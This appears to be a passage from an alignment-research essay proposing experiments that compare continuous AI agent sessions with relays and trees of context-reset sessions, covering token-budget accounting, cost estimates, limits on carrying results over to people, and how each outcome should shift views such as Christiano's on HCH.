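An AI version of the test can repeat every condition with identical workers. In the first arm, one session runs to the end. In the second, the organisers clear the model's context at regular intervals but keep its files. In the third, they clear both. *Humanize MLE Agents* (2026) describes a system like the second arm, in which a session ends after at most k experiments and the next starts with an empty context, the shared files and the best result so far. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) makes a similar comparison over a series of tasks, between agents that keep their session and files from one task to the next and agents that start each task with neither. Its agents can't exploit the test scores of their intermediate submissions because they can't see them.

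The arms of the test need equal budgets, but researchers disagree about how to measure them. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) points out that agents working in parallel can do more computing than one agent in the same time, and counts all the tokens the models read and write. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) firmly caps the total tokens the agents write, including hidden reasoning and messages, and reports the tokens they read separately. According to that paper, Kim and colleagues matched budgets more loosely, as an average over trials.

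A fairer budget would count everything an agent writes, plus each piece of text the first time a session reads it. An agent usually rereads its context at every step, so counting all of that rereading exaggerates how much clearing its memory reduces the work. An agent that takes 100 steps and adds 1,000 tokens at each reads about five million tokens. If the same 100 steps are split into ten sessions, the agents read only about one million, even if each session starts with 5,000 tokens of notes. Counting only what agents write avoids this distortion but leaves out the reading each new session does to catch up.

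Suppose a project takes one million tokens by this measure and fits in the model's context window. Otherwise, compaction would turn the continuous worker into a relay. The organisers could divide the million tokens among 2, 4, 13 or 52 sessions. For each of 30 tasks, they would run all four divisions with and without handovers, plus one uninterrupted session, for a total of 270 conditions. Ten runs of each would use 2.7 billion tokens. Carlini's agents read two billion tokens for just under $20,000, so even giving the teams up to eight times the budget should be affordable.

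Much of the result wouldn't carry over to people:

- An agent's catch-up cost is no guide to a scientist's, because agents read so much faster.
- Copies of one model may understand each other's notes unusually well.
- The experiment tests the loss of memory but hardly tests the loss of skill, because a model's training stays the same however long the session lasts.
- A long session can make a model worse. *Stateless Language Agents* describes evidence that agents at first improve faster than repeated fresh attempts but later fall behind them. A labour ratio below one might therefore mean only that the continuous worker was weak.
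- Nobody knows how many tokens correspond to a scientist's week.

### Which result should change whose mind

| Result | Who should reconsider |
|---|---|
| Week-long teams match the continuous workers on tasks with wide state and no automatic checking, and separate attempts do not | The commenter who expected newcomers to spend the whole week catching up |
| Relays and trees both level off below the continuous workers, even with eight times the labour | Christiano, for tasks of that kind |
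| Relays level off but trees do not | Anyone who treats an objection to relays as an objection to HCH |
| Separate attempts do as well as the team | Anyone who expects the team's success to continue on longer projects |
| Ten-minute workers succeed, and one of them can explain the result alone | Zhu |
| The team passes the examination together, but no single worker passes | Anyone who thinks equal results are enough to make the team a trustworthy supervisor |

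The full-length human experiment should carry the most weight in the first two rows. A failure with 46-minute workers should barely change Christiano's view if most of them spent their time understanding the question. Success by AI agents should also do little to persuade someone whose doubts are about how fast people can read.

If both sides gave probabilities for the result, a neutral observer could work out how far to change their mind. Suppose Christiano gives a team an 80 per cent chance of success on a particular task and the commenter gives it 30 per cent. If the team succeeds, an observer who had thought both views equally likely should give Christiano's view a probability of about 73 per cent. If the two estimates had been 80 and 75 per cent, the same success would raise that probability to only 52 per cent. The organisers could collect such estimates for a long list of tasks, and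 find the ones that divide the two sides, before paying anyone to start work.
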